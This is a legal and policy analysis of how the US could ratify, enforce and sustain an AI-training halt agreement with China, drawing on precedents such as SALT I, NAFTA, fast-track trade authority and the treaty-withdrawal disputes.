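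The Supreme Court left the matter unsettled in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). President Carter was ending the defense treaty with Taiwan as part of recognizing the government in Beijing. The treaty allowed withdrawal, but Carter had not asked for the approval of the Senate or Congress, and Senator Barry Goldwater and other lawmakers sued. The Court ordered the case dismissed, but no single reason had a majority. Four justices thought this was a political question, which the elected branches must settle between themselves. Justice Powell thought the case had come too early. A federal court dismissed a similar challenge in 2002, after President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty.

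Most scholars now think that a President may withdraw from a treaty alone if the treaty permits withdrawal and Congress has not forbidden it. The Justice Department claimed in 2020 that this power belongs exclusively to the President and that Congress cannot restrict it. In 2023, Congress passed a law that forbids a President to leave NATO without the consent of the Senate or an act of Congress. No court has ruled on whether that law is constitutional.

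*Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (Nevitt and Patel, 2026) describes a stricter view from Harold Koh, a former State Department legal adviser. His "mirror image rule" would require approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate to leave a treaty. The rule would make a halt agreement more durable, but it has little support in recent practice, and no court has adopted it.

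Congress could include a ban like the NATO one in the implementing legislation for a halt. China would then have somewhat more reason to trust the agreement, although a President who accepted the Justice Department's claim might ignore the ban.

It is also unclear who could go to court to enforce it. In Schonhardt (2026), *Trump erased the Senate's 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, Koh points out that climate change harms everybody, so it is hard for one person to show an unusual injury. The same could be true of the danger from advanced AI. An AI company could probably sue over the start of a halt, but the people the halt protected might be unable to sue over its end.

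### Whether old consent survives withdrawal

If a President can withdraw from a treaty without the Senate's approval, a later President may want to rejoin it without asking the Senate again. Galbraith argues in *Rejoining Treaties* that this is usually lawful, because the Senate's original consent remains in effect after withdrawal. The Senate's resolutions of consent typically do not rule out a second ratification, and everyone already accepts that they outlast the session in which they passed.

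She also points to UNESCO, the UN's cultural organization. The United States left it under Reagan, and George W. Bush rejoined in 2003, apparently relying on the statute that had authorized the original membership. Her other argument is about the balance of power, because one President could erase a vote by two-thirds of the Senate if withdrawal cancelled consent.

Galbraith accepts several limits on the President's power to rejoin a treaty. The original Senate resolution might not allow a second ratification, or two-thirds of the Senate might later change it. Congress could also pass a statute that bars rejoining. A state can often rejoin a multilateral treaty that is open to all states, but a treaty between two states can be revived only if both agree.

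Rademaker published the main criticism in January 2021, writing about the Open Skies Treaty, which lets its members fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. The Senate had approved the treaty in 1993, and Trump had withdrawn from it in November 2020. Rademaker argued that the Senate's resolution authorized only one act of ratification. He warned that, under Galbraith's theory, a President might revive the defense treaty with Taiwan by relying on a 1955 Senate vote, and so commit the country to a possible war with China. He also asked why, under that theory, a President couldn't reappoint a former cabinet secretary without a new confirmation vote.

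Galbraith (2021), in *The President's Authority to Rejoin the Open Skies Treaty*, replied that the Constitution requires a fresh nomination for each appointment but has no such rule for treaties. She wrote that Congress or the Senate could block a return to the Taiwan treaty, and that a President who can leave almost every treaty but rejoin none has more power over the Senate's decisions than one who can also rejoin them. She acknowledged knowing of no case in which the United States had rejoined a treaty. President Biden did not rejoin Open Skies, so her argument remained untested.

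Rademaker's objection is strongest for very old votes, because senators in 1955 could not have judged what a promise to defend Taiwan would mean today. It is less convincing when one President leaves a treaty and the next wants to rejoin two years later. In both cases, he objects to using the Senate's consent twice. He does not dispute that a President can wait seven years before first using it, so even on his view a President could probably ratify a standby text long after the Senate approved it.

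### The climate convention as a test

In January 2026 President Trump directed the United States to leave the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, the 1992 treaty that underlies later climate agreements. The Senate had approved it in 1992 by voice vote, with no opposition. The government sent formal notice on February 27, 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect exactly a year later, according to the United Nations' notification to other members, *United States of America* (2026). The United States is still a member in December 2026, so nobody can yet test whether it could rejoin.

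A new President could test this in 2029. Democrats at the November 2026 climate summit promised that the United States would return to the Paris Agreement (Volcovici, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*, 2026). Only members of the convention can join that agreement (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), so the President would first have to rejoin the convention, which takes 90 days under its terms, and then join the Paris Agreement, which takes another 30.

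In Just Security's *Legal and Practical Implications of the U.S. Withdrawal*, Galbraith and the former climate negotiator Sue Biniaz argue that the Senate's 1992 vote would be enough for a President to rejoin. Nevitt and Patel agree, and expect courts to be as reluctant to stop a President from rejoining as they have been to stop one from leaving. Scientific American reports that other experts doubt the Senate's consent lasts forever. Michael Gerrard of Columbia University told Schonhardt that courts have never decided the question and might decline to.

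If the United States rejoined the climate convention, that would be only modest evidence that it could rejoin a halt agreement. The convention is open to almost every state and imposes general duties, such as reporting emissions. The United States could hardly rejoin a halt agreement unless China accepted its return. By then, American companies might also have trained the models the agreement was meant to prevent.

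Governments that expect to stop and restart a halt should put both steps in the agreement's text. The Senate would then approve the restart along with the rest of the agreement, and the President would not need to rely on its earlier consent to join a second time.

### What the Senate could approve for a halt

A finished standby text is much closer to existing practice than an advance resolution. Senators would hold hearings on actual articles, attach conditions and pass a resolution in the usual form. The only new element would be the president's reason for waiting to ratify after the Senate consents. Presidents have waited before because a domestic law was missing, whereas here they would wait for a danger to become serious enough. The usual wording of a resolution does not seem to prevent that.

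Advance consent to an unwritten agreement makes more sense if negotiations can't start until the crisis begins. China might refuse to discuss a halt for years and then agree to one within a week. A standby text would be of little use if China had never accepted its terms. A broad resolution might still cover whatever the two governments wrote, though its limits could turn out to be wrong, as the limit for Algiers did.

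Either approach would need the same two-thirds majority, so it would need votes from both Republicans and Democrats in the Senate that convenes in January 2027. Voting early would relieve the time pressure, because a process as long as New START's 258 days would do no harm if it finished before anyone needed the agreement.

Seeking the Senate's consent in advance might lose votes. The senators who approved the Limited Test Ban Treaty in 1963 had lived through the Cuban missile crisis the year before, whereas the Senate would consider a standby agreement before any comparable scare. If 34 senators voted against it, the President could try again when the danger was more obvious, or ask both houses to approve the agreement by majority vote.

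## Arms limits approved by both houses: the SALT I Interim Agreement

Both houses of Congress have voted once to approve a major limit on American nuclear weapons. On May 26, 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements in Moscow, the main results of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). The ABM Treaty limited each country's missile defenses and had no end date. The Interim Agreement froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles for five years, which gave the two governments time to negotiate a fuller treaty. Nixon sent the ABM Treaty to the Senate under Article II. He asked both houses to approve the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, which takes a simple majority in each and has the force of an ordinary statute.

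### How the package moved through Congress

The State Department (1972) recommended this split in a letter to Nixon on June 10, describing the Interim Agreement as "limited in scope and time". The Interim Agreement could still take effect only if the ABM Treaty did, so its supporters needed a two-thirds Senate vote for the ABM Treaty anyway.

The freeze required little of the United States at first. The agreement's text, published by the Federation of American Scientists, bars both countries from starting to build more fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles after July 1, 1972. According to the Aerospace Corporation (2021), the United States had 1,054 of these launchers at the time and was building none, while the Soviet Union had an estimated 1,618 in operation or under construction. Each side could add submarine launchers up to a ceiling, but only by dismantling older launchers.

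Henry Jackson, a Democratic senator from Washington State, objected to the Soviet lead in the number of launchers. The administration answered that the United States was ahead in bombers, overseas bases and missiles with several warheads. "You cannot freeze technology," Jackson replied, according to an article in the Congressional Record (1972). He presumably meant that the Soviet Union could catch up in technology during the freeze, but the United States could not catch up in launchers. His amendment urged the President to seek a later treaty that would not hold the United States to lower limits than the Soviet Union. The White House came to support the idea after Jackson dropped a harsher proposal, which had threatened to end the agreement over a Soviet buildup.

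The House had passed the resolution on August 18 by 330 votes to 7, according to *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566*, a page in Voteview's database of congressional votes. Voteview records that the Senate adopted Jackson's amendment on September 14 by 56 votes to 35, and that the House, which then had to vote again, accepted the change on September 25 by 308 votes to 4. Nixon signed the resolution on September 30. It became *Public Law 92-448* (1972) and authorized him to accept the agreement.

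| | ABM Treaty | Interim Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Unlimited | Five years |
| Who approved it | Two-thirds of the Senate | A majority of each house |
| Last vote in Congress | August 3, 1972 (Senate, 88–2) | September 25, 1972 (House, 308–4) |
| Days from signature to last vote | 69 | 122 |
| Entry into force | October 3, 1972 | October 3, 1972 |

The Interim Agreement needed a smaller majority but took almost twice as long. Thirty-eight of its 122 days fell between the two House votes, and the House held the second only because of Jackson's amendment.

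The amendment did not change the Interim Agreement, so the Soviet Union did not have to accept anything new. It mattered more for the next negotiation. In Vladivostok in 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed on equal ceilings of 2,400 missile launchers and bombers. Congress could put a similar instruction in a resolution approving an AI halt, such as forbidding the President to accept any later limit that leaves China with more computing power. That might reassure some senators, but it would make the limits in a standby text harder to update.

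SALT I is weaker evidence for the majority route than it first appears, because the Senate had approved the companion treaty almost unanimously and would probably have given the Interim Agreement two-thirds as well. Congress has not yet used a joint resolution to approve a major arms limit that lacked the votes to pass as a treaty. The agreement was also easier to accept than a halt would be because, like the Limited Test Ban Treaty, it needed no inspectors. Satellites could count the launchers.

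### Stopping before Congress had voted

The two governments agreed to observe the texts' prohibitions before approval and entry into force, unless one of them gave notice that it would not go ahead. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird suspended work on a missile defense site in Montana that the ABM Treaty would forbid.

Nixon's lawyers had to consider whether this standstill was itself an arms limit that needed approval. In the Justice Department's *Implementation of Standstill Agreement Pending Approval of ABM Treaty* (1972), they admitted that a "technical argument" could be made that it was. They concluded that the standstill was lawful because Nixon was asking Congress to approve the lasting agreements and was only preserving the situation in the meantime. They also relied on a state's duty not to defeat the object and purpose of a treaty it has signed.

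This is a useful precedent for a crisis because it let a freeze begin at signature. But the lawyers were dealing with projects that the government was paying for. The government could cancel its contracts under their standard terms, and the lawyers thought the President could also decline to spend the money Congress had provided, a power Congress restricted in 1974. Under a standstill with China, the government could likewise stop training in its own laboratories at once, but it could stop training at private companies only if a statute already in force allowed it.

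### The law that requires a treaty or a statute

The lawyers were interpreting a provision of the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, now section 2573(b) of Title 22 of the U.S. Code. It forbids any action, under any statute, that would oblige the United States to limit its "Armed Forces or armaments" in "a militarily significant manner", unless the President uses the treaty power or Congress authorizes the action by "further affirmative legislation". Congress added the words about military significance in 1994, so minor limits no longer need approval under this provision.

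A President might argue that the law restricts only actions taken under statutes, not those taken under the President's own constitutional powers. In 1972 the Justice Department read it more broadly, as meant to stop Presidents from making arms limitation agreements on their own. The law does not cover steps that create no obligation. The Congressional Research Service's *Next Steps in Nuclear Arms Control with Russia* describes how the United States has also cut its nuclear forces through informal understandings and on its own initiative. When the Interim Agreement expired in October 1977, each government simply announced that it would keep observing the limits for the time being.

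No court seems to have decided whether the law applies to AI. The answer probably depends on whose training an agreement limits and what the models are for.

If a cap covered civilian training and exempted the military, a President could probably agree to it without breaking this law. An AI model that writes software or answers customers' questions is not an armament in the ordinary sense. Section 2576, in the same chapter of the U.S. Code, supports this reading because it lists "technology with potential military application" separately from armaments. A senator could object that the armed forces buy their best models from private companies, so a civilian cap would hold back the military too. But a limit on aluminum or computer chips would have the same effect, and few people would call those armaments. Companies would not have to obey the cap, though, until Congress passed another law.

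A cap that also binds defense laboratories is a closer case. An Air Force laboratory is part of the armed forces, but contractors run the nuclear weapons laboratories for the Energy Department. Section 2576 also distinguishes research on weapons from the weapons themselves, so one could argue that a cap on training restricts only research. This argument seems weak if military planners expect AI to decide which side wins a war. Under the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP, a defense laboratory could not train a model as large as DeepSeek-V3. That restriction would be hard to call militarily insignificant, so a careful President would assume that the law applied.

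The law would clearly apply to a ban on models built for weapons, such as software that selects targets or flies combat drones, because the ban would limit armaments directly. The only real question would be whether the limit was significant.

Exempting the military would avoid this legal problem but would probably ruin the agreement, because China and the United States would each suspect the other of continuing its most advanced training at a military base. Any halt worth signing would therefore probably fall under the 1961 law, at least in part. Under that law, the President could not act alone but could seek approval from either two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses.

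### The Senate's objections

Senators have tried to rule out the second option. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) limited the tanks, artillery and aircraft that NATO and the Soviet bloc could keep on the continent. The Senate consented to it in November 1991 by 90 votes to 4, according to Voteview. In the resolution, the Senate declared that it intended to approve militarily significant arms limits only as treaties. It made a similar declaration in its 1992 resolution on START.

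Such a declaration has little legal force. The *New START US Senate Resolution of Ratification* (2010) draws the usual distinction between conditions, which bind the President, and declarations, which "express the intent of the Senate". A later Senate can change its mind. If both houses pass a joint resolution, the Senate has agreed to use one by voting for it.

The Senate has not been consistent either. When it approved the INF Treaty in 1988, it required that any new interpretation be authorized by the Senate or by statute. In the New START resolution, it required that new limits on missile defense or long-range non-nuclear weapons receive the Senate's consent under Article II, not just a statute.

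Congress as a whole has been inconsistent, even within a single year. When it rewrote the 1961 law in April 1994, it kept the option of approving arms limits by statute. But that autumn it passed a defense act under which only an agreement made through the treaty power could substantively modify the ABM Treaty (quoted in the Heritage Foundation's *Clinton is Bypassing the Senate on the ABM Treaty*). When senators proposed a similar provision in 1996, the Justice Department (1996) objected that it intruded on the President's power to interpret and carry out treaties.

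Later that year, the Justice Department's *Validity of Congressional-Executive Agreements that Substantially Modify the United States' Obligations* (1996) concluded that Congress can authorize the President to change even an arms control treaty without the Senate's separate consent, provided the other countries agree. It based this on Congress's powers over war and defense and on two centuries of practice. But it lists only three military or political agreements since 1970 that Congress had approved by statute: the SALT I Interim Agreement and two that set up American monitoring and peacekeeping in the Sinai desert. It also quotes a State Department lawyer who observed in 1988 that recent Presidents had submitted every significant arms control agreement but one as a treaty.

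In a footnote to the same opinion, the Justice Department saw no difference between authorization and "pre"-authorization, because in either case Congress has to act before the President's step takes legal effect. On this view, a law passed years before a crisis could count as the "further affirmative legislation" that the 1961 act requires. The opinion guides officials in the executive branch but does not bind the courts or the Senate. The Congressional Record shows a senator reading parts of it aloud during a 1997 debate on changes to the CFE Treaty. Clinton had submitted those changes for consent by a two-thirds vote of the Senate.

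### Can a statute replace the two-thirds vote?

Lawyers have argued about this since the 1940s, when many feared that a minority of senators would keep the United States out of the United Nations, as had happened with the League of Nations. McDougal and Lans (1945), in *Treaties and Congressional-Executive or Presidential Agreements*, argued that a President may choose either procedure and should generally prefer approval by both houses.

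Much of their case is historical. The Constitutional Convention of 1787 left the House out partly because it expected senators to help negotiate treaties and thought the House too large to keep secrets. Presidents soon stopped negotiating alongside the Senate, so that reason no longer applied. In the last weeks of the Convention, a motion to replace the two-thirds rule with a majority of all senators failed by only six states to five. McDougal and Lans added that a President eventually needs the House anyway, for money and legislation. They were content to leave the treaty clause in the Constitution as "a sort of constitutional vermiform appendix".

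Their main opponent was Edwin Borchard, also a Yale law professor, who had already dismissed the claim that executive agreements were the more democratic method as "subversive propaganda". Borchard held that the Constitution provides one procedure for treaties and another for amendments, so people who dislike the two-thirds rule should amend it. In May 1945 the House passed an amendment that would have let a majority of both houses approve treaties, but the Senate never acted on it. This slightly supports Borchard's argument, because the amendment would have been largely unnecessary if a statute could already achieve the same result.

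The argument resumed in the 1990s, after Congress approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) and the agreement creating the World Trade Organization by statute. Laurence Tribe of Harvard objected in a 1995 article that if a President can always go to both houses instead of the Senate alone, the treaty clause, the Constitution's most specific rule about international agreements, becomes optional. He did not think that every agreement had to be a treaty. The Constitution forbids the American states to make any "treaty" but lets them make an "agreement or compact" with a foreign power if Congress consents, so its drafters evidently knew of lesser kinds of agreement.

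Nobody has found a reliable line between the two kinds, which is the weakness of this view. But a halt would probably be on the treaty side of any such line, because it would bind the country for years, let in foreign inspectors and restrict a technology that both governments consider vital to their security.

In *Treaties' End*, Hathaway (2008) made the fullest modern case for replacing the two-thirds vote. She examined American agreements from the last two decades of the twentieth century and found that practice fitted neither the theory that Senate approval and approval by both houses are interchangeable nor the theory that each has its own sphere. Presidents sent trade agreements to both houses and human rights agreements to the Senate, but used either procedure for investment agreements. Most multilateral agreements did not go through the Senate as treaties, so the choice of procedure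 did not follow importance in any obvious way. She also compared the law of nearly every country and found almost no parallel to the American treaty clause.

Hathaway traces the division to the regional interests of the slaveholding states, and later to senators who feared that human rights treaties would undermine racial segregation. She argues that approval by both houses is more democratic, because the House takes part, and harder for a small group of senators to block. She also considers the resulting commitments more reliable, because the approving statute can put the agreement into domestic law at once and restrict the President's power to withdraw.

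That last claim matters most for a halt, and there is evidence on both sides. A single statute that approved the agreement, banned the training and restricted withdrawal would avoid the 18-month gap that followed ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention. But in 2019 the legal scholar Julian Nyarko reported that US treaties tended to last longer than US executive agreements. This may be only because Presidents choose the treaty procedure for promises they expect to keep. Even so, a Chinese negotiator could reasonably read a President's choice of the easier procedure as a sign of weaker support.

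Hathaway accepts only agreements that Congress approves after the President has negotiated them, and considers those authorized beforehand "not equivalent" to treaties. A statute that told the President to negotiate some kind of halt would therefore fail her test, but a finished standby text would meet it, even if it lay unused for years, because Congress would have voted on the actual wording. She also quotes a warning from Louis Henkin, a leading authority on foreign relations law, who generally thought the two procedures interchangeable but expected doubts if a President used a statute for "a major alliance or disarmament arrangement".

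### The NAFTA lawsuit

A lawsuit over NAFTA gave the courts a chance to settle the dispute. The Senate had passed the implementing bill in November 1993 by 61 votes to 38, five short of two-thirds. The Made in the USA Foundation and labor unions sued to void the agreement, arguing that the Senate had never consented to it as a treaty. A federal trial court in Alabama ruled in 1999 that Congress could approve NAFTA by statute. In 2001 the appeals court set that ruling aside and dismissed the case, holding that whether such an agreement needs the Senate's consent is a political question. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

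NAFTA therefore stayed in force, but no higher court ruled that its approval had been constitutional. The appeals court also limited its decision to international commercial agreements such as NAFTA. A halt would be very costly for commercial companies, but its purpose would be security, so another court might treat it differently.

### What remains uncertain for a halt

An AI company could sue over a halt on the same theory, but winning might not help it much. Congress can regulate data centers under its power over interstate commerce, whether or not there is an agreement with China. Even if a court found that the agreement should have been a treaty, the domestic ban could still stand as an ordinary statute, as long as Congress had not made the ban depend on the agreement.

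If a later American government claimed that the agreement had never been valid, China could also cite Article 46 of the Vienna Convention. Under that article, a state cannot escape an agreement because it broke its own rules on making treaties, unless the breach was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance. Congress has approved international agreements by statute for decades, so the United States would struggle to show that doing so again was a manifest breach.

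The Senate is a bigger risk than the courts. It would take 41 senators to block a joint resolution on a halt by filibuster, compared with 34 to block a treaty, so a united Democratic caucus would need four Republican votes in 2027 instead of 11. But some senators who favored a halt might vote no to defend the Senate's role, and they could cite the declarations of 1991 and 1992. The House would also have to agree, and neither house would face a deadline.

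## Trade promotion authority: a guaranteed vote on a finished text

Under trade promotion authority, formerly called fast track, Congress sets goals for trade talks and requires the President to consult its members during them. In return, both houses agree to vote on the finished text by a deadline, with no amendments and no filibuster. Congress has approved 17 major trade agreements since 1979, all but one under these rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024).

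Trade promotion authority is the closest thing American law has to a ready-made procedure for approving an AI halt agreement. Congress still has to vote after the President signs, so the procedure settles less in advance than people often assume. Older tariff provisions in trade law let the President put some agreements into effect without another vote.

### Where the bargain came from

In 1962 Congress gave the President five years to negotiate tariff cuts in the Kennedy Round, a set of talks among members of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT). The talks spread to other obstacles to trade, such as customs rules, and in 1966 Congress passed a resolution telling President Johnson not to negotiate on those. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* (2015), Johnson ignored the resolution and returned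 with two agreements that would have required changes in American law. Congress declined to make the changes.

By 1974 the Senate Finance Committee was reporting that trading partners were unwilling to negotiate unless Congress would consider the result within a definite time. Some members also feared that an ordinary debate, with amendments, would bring back the lobbying that Congress had tried to escape by handing trade talks to the President. The Trade Act of 1974 therefore limited debate and banned amendments. Congress has barely changed those rules since, and later laws have mostly changed what a President must do to qualify for them.

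China would have the same worry about a halt agreement. Its negotiators might make their last concession on inspectors, and the Senate might then rewrite the article on inspections.

### The 2015 law, step by step

The latest version is the Bipartisan Congressional Trade Priorities and Accountability Act of 2015. Congress used it once for a comprehensive agreement, the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA.

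| Step | Rule in the 2015 law | USMCA |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of talks to Congress | At least 90 days before talks | May 18, 2017 (talks began August 16) |
| Publication of detailed objectives | At least 30 days before talks | July 17, 2017 |
| Notice of intent to sign | At least 90 days before signature | August 31, 2018 |
| Publication of the text | At least 60 days before signature | September 30, 2018 |
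| Signature | No deadline | November 30, 2018 |
| List of changes needed in US law | Within 60 days after signature | January 29, 2019 |
| Official report on economic effects | Within 105 days after signature | April 18, 2019 (late, after a government shutdown) |
| Final text and draft administrative plan to Congress | At least 30 days before the bill | May 30, 2019 |
| Implementing bill | No deadline | December 13, 2019 |
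| House vote | Within 60 session days of the bill | December 19, 2019 (385–41) |
| Senate vote | Within 90 session days of the bill | January 16, 2020 (89–10) |
| Entry into force | At least 30 days after the President reports that the other parties are ready to comply | July 1, 2020 |

Under the U.S. Code's *Implementation of trade agreements*, an agreement enters into force for the United States "if (and only if)" the President completes the notices and submissions and Congress enacts the implementing bill. The bill approves the agreement and makes any changes to American law that the agreement requires.

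Members of Congress have most of their influence before the bill is introduced. The Congressional Research Service's *Implementing Bills for Trade Agreements* describes "mock markups", in which the House Ways and Means Committee and the Senate Finance Committee debate and amend an unofficial draft. They send the result to the President, who doesn't have to accept it. In 2006 the Finance Committee unanimously supported an amendment to the draft bill for a trade agreement with Oman. The Bush administration left the amendment out, and Congress passed the bill.

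Once the President submits the bill, the leaders of both parties must have it introduced in each house that day, or on the next day the house sits. The U.S. Code's *Bills implementing trade agreements on nontariff barriers and resolutions approving commercial agreements* gives the committees 45 days to report the bill, after which they automatically lose control of it. A final vote must follow within 15 days. Any member can move to take up the bill, and opponents cannot debate that motion. Debate on the bill itself lasts at most 20 hours in each house. Nobody can offer an amendment, and the presiding officer may not entertain a request for unanimous consent to allow one.

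The 90-day maximum comes from a rule in the Constitution that bills to raise revenue must start in the House. Trade bills nearly always change tariffs, so the House takes up to 60 days and the Senate may then take 30 more. Only days when the chamber is in session count, so the process can last many months. Both houses could consider a halt bill at the same time if it contained no taxes or tariffs, which would cut the maximum to 60 session days in each.

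Because debate in the Senate is limited, a bill needs only a majority there. A united Democratic caucus could therefore approve a halt agreement in 2027 with no Republican votes. Trade agreements have seldom needed this lower threshold. Since 1979, only the 2005 agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic has passed the Senate with fewer than 60 votes, receiving 55. For the others, the deadline and the ban on amendments probably mattered more than the limit on debate.

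The required waiting periods would delay a halt agreement. Even if American and Chinese negotiators could write the text in one day, they would have to wait 90 days before starting and at least 60 more between publishing the text and signing it, so they could not sign before the 150th day. Congress can shorten these waits, and in 1984 it waived the 90-day notice for an agreement with Israel.

The 2015 law also denies fast track to agreements with any country in the lowest tier of the State Department's annual report on human trafficking, unless the President states in writing that the country has taken concrete steps to improve. The State Department has put China in that tier for years. Any side deal that the President does not disclose to Congress before the bill is introduced has no effect in American law. Negotiators who wanted to keep some methods of monitoring data centers secret would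 at least have to show them to Congress.

### What happened to the USMCA

On August 31, 2018, the Trump administration gave notice of its intent to sign, so that Mexico's outgoing president could sign on November 30, his last full day in office.

Congress then took 412 days to finish voting, compared with 258 for New START. Democrats won the House in the November 2018 elections, and their leaders wanted stronger rules on labor and enforcement and weaker protection for drug makers. Trump could have started the guaranteed timetable by submitting the bill in the summer of 2019, but he held it back while his trade negotiator bargained with the Democrats. On December 10 the three governments signed changes to the agreement. That timetable began only when the bill reached Congress three days later, and the Senate passed it 34 days after that.

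The ban on amendments did not prevent changes to the USMCA after Mexico and Canada had signed it in 2018. Members of Congress got the changes they wanted by making clear that they wouldn't support the agreement without them. Congress also obtained changes to the agreements with Peru and South Korea after they were signed. Members had less time than usual to study the revised USMCA. They did not receive the revised text before the bill was introduced, and the committees held no mock markup, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA)* (2022).

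China would probably find a second negotiation harder to accept than Mexico did, since it would be giving up more and might suspect the delay was a tactic. If Congress wants changes to a halt agreement, it should demand them while the text is still on standby.

### Tariff proclamation: approval before the agreement exists

The 2015 law set a timetable for Congress to vote on trade agreements, but it did not approve any agreement. A similar law for an AI halt would save time at the end of the process. After the President signed the halt agreement, it still would not bind the United States until both houses had voted for it, and a majority of either house could reject it.

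Tariff law has gone further since 1934. Congress had raised tariffs steeply in 1930, other countries had retaliated, and American exporters wanted relief. The Reciprocal Trade Agreements Act let the President make agreements with other governments to change tariffs and then apply the new rates by proclamation, a formal presidential order. Congress did not vote on the agreements, but the Act barred the President from raising or lowering any tariff by more than 50 percent of its existing rate. Roosevelt's administration had proposed the bill without a time limit, and the House added one of three years.

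Congress renewed this authority 11 times. Presidents used it for dozens of agreements with individual countries, and Truman used it to put the original GATT into effect. Later versions kept the same structure but changed the limits on tariff cuts, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Authority to Address Tariff Barriers in Trade Agreements* (2025). The 1974 act allowed cuts of up to 60 percent. The acts of 1988, 2002 and 2015 went back to 50 percent but let the President abolish a tariff that was already below 5 percent.

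The 2015 law therefore contained two separate powers:

| | Tariff proclamation authority | Fast track |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Tariff changes within set limits | Tariffs and other trade rules |
| What Congress approves beforehand | The President's power to agree to the changes and apply them | Objectives and a voting procedure |
| Vote in Congress after signature | None | Both houses |
| Example | Agreement with the European Union, 2020 | USMCA |

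The agreement with the European Union covered only 11 categories of goods, including crystal glassware and cigarette lighters. The two sides concluded it in November 2020, and Trump applied it by proclamation in December. A larger agreement with Japan, concluded in October 2019, cut or abolished tariffs on 241 categories, and Trump proclaimed it before the end of the year. Some members of Congress objected that it also changed a quota on Japanese beef, and doubted that a power to cut tariffs covered quotas, but the agreement went ahead. Disputes like this are likely whenever Congress approves something in advance, because a President has good reason to interpret the limits loosely.

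A cap on AI training, like a tariff, is a number, so Congress could let the President agree with China on any cap between, say, 10^23 and 10^25 FLOP and apply it by proclamation. Congress could also let the President lower the cap within that range as training methods improved, which would partly solve the problem of a standby text going out of date.

Most of a halt agreement, however, consists of rules rather than numbers. Inspections, the consolidation of chips and the ban on some kinds of research are closer to the customs and safety rules that trade negotiators call nontariff barriers. In 1974 Congress could have let the President change such laws by proclamation too, but it refused and created fast track so that it would vote on each agreement. Congress would probably be just as unwilling to let a President write the rules for inspecting private data centers.

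The comparison is also weaker because a halt is a bigger decision. The 50 percent limit kept any single mistake fairly small, and a later President or Congress could raise a tariff again. Activating a halt would stop an industry's main work on the day it took effect, whatever cap the President chose within the range. Congress would have to limit that power in another way, such as by specifying when the President may use it and how long it lasts.

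A halt law could still borrow from both fast track and proclamation authority. Fast track could bring the finished standby text to a vote before a crisis, so that Congress approved the inspections and penalties in detail. Activation and later changes to the cap would follow the model of proclamation authority. If the law copied only fast track, the country would enter the crisis with only a promise of a vote.

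### How the House stopped the clock on Colombia

Even that promise is weak, because the Constitution lets each house make its own rules, and one Congress cannot take this power away from the next. Congress acknowledged in the acts of 1974 and 2015 that either house may change the fast-track rules "at any time", in the same way as any other rule.

President George W. Bush's government signed a trade agreement with Colombia on November 22, 2006. Democratic leaders in the House objected to it, mainly because of the murders of trade unionists in Colombia, but Bush submitted the bill to implement it on April 8, 2008. Under fast track, the House would have had to vote within 60 session days. On April 10 it voted 224 to 195 to suspend, for this bill, both the timetable for the committees and the floor vote and the motion that lets any member bring the bill to the floor. The ban on amendments remained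 in place, but the House no longer had to vote on the bill.

Neither the Senate nor the President had any say in this. The bill affected tariffs, so the Senate could not bypass the House by passing its own. Neither chamber took further action, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

The agreement could still be approved under the authority because it had been signed before the authority expired in 2007, and the law set no deadline for submitting it. President Obama sent it back to Congress in October 2011, after Colombia agreed to a plan to protect workers. On October 12, 1,785 days after the signing, the House approved it by 262 votes to 167 and the Senate by 66 to 33.

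The Senate would find it harder to stop the clock, because opponents can filibuster a resolution to change its rules. In 2015 Congress gave each house a new kind of resolution to withdraw fast track from an agreement when the President has not consulted properly, but senators can filibuster that too. More simply, a majority in either house could decline to take up the bill, either by making no motion to do so or by voting the motion down, and it is unclear how anyone could then enforce the deadline.

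The trade experts Hal Shapiro and Lael Brainard, whom the Congressional Research Service quotes, called the statutory guarantees "technically quite fragile" and thought fast track's real power came from the political understanding behind it. That understanding has mostly held. The House has withdrawn the timetable from one agreement in half a century, and by 2022 Congress had eventually approved every agreement submitted under fast track. But that record includes only the agreements Presidents chose to submit. Obama's government signed the Trans-Pacific Partnership with 11 other countries in February 2016 but never sent Congress a bill, and Trump withdrew from the agreement in January 2017.

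Congress should vote on a halt agreement early, because a House majority could cancel a promised vote in an afternoon, perhaps in the middle of the crisis the agreement was meant for. If Congress had already approved the standby text by statute, opponents would have to repeal the statute. That requires both houses to pass the repeal and the President to sign it, or two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

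### Why Congress does not order the President to negotiate

Fast track does not require the President to use it. A Congress that wanted a halt might prefer to order the President to negotiate one, but that order would conflict with the President's control of diplomacy.

In *Curtiss-Wright* (1936), the Supreme Court wrote that the President alone negotiates for the United States and that Congress is "powerless to invade" this field. The Court has since retreated from some of the opinion's broader language. In *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), it still recognized that the President has a unique role in communicating with other governments, but added that Congress makes the law in foreign affairs as it does at home. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (2025) discusses both cases.

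The Justice Department has long held that only the President may decide the time, scope and objectives of negotiations. In 2011, after Congress barred the White House science office from spending money on cooperation with China, the department applied this view and concluded that the ban was unconstitutional where it prevented officials from conducting diplomacy for the President. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, disagreed and found that the science office had broken the law by hosting Chinese officials.

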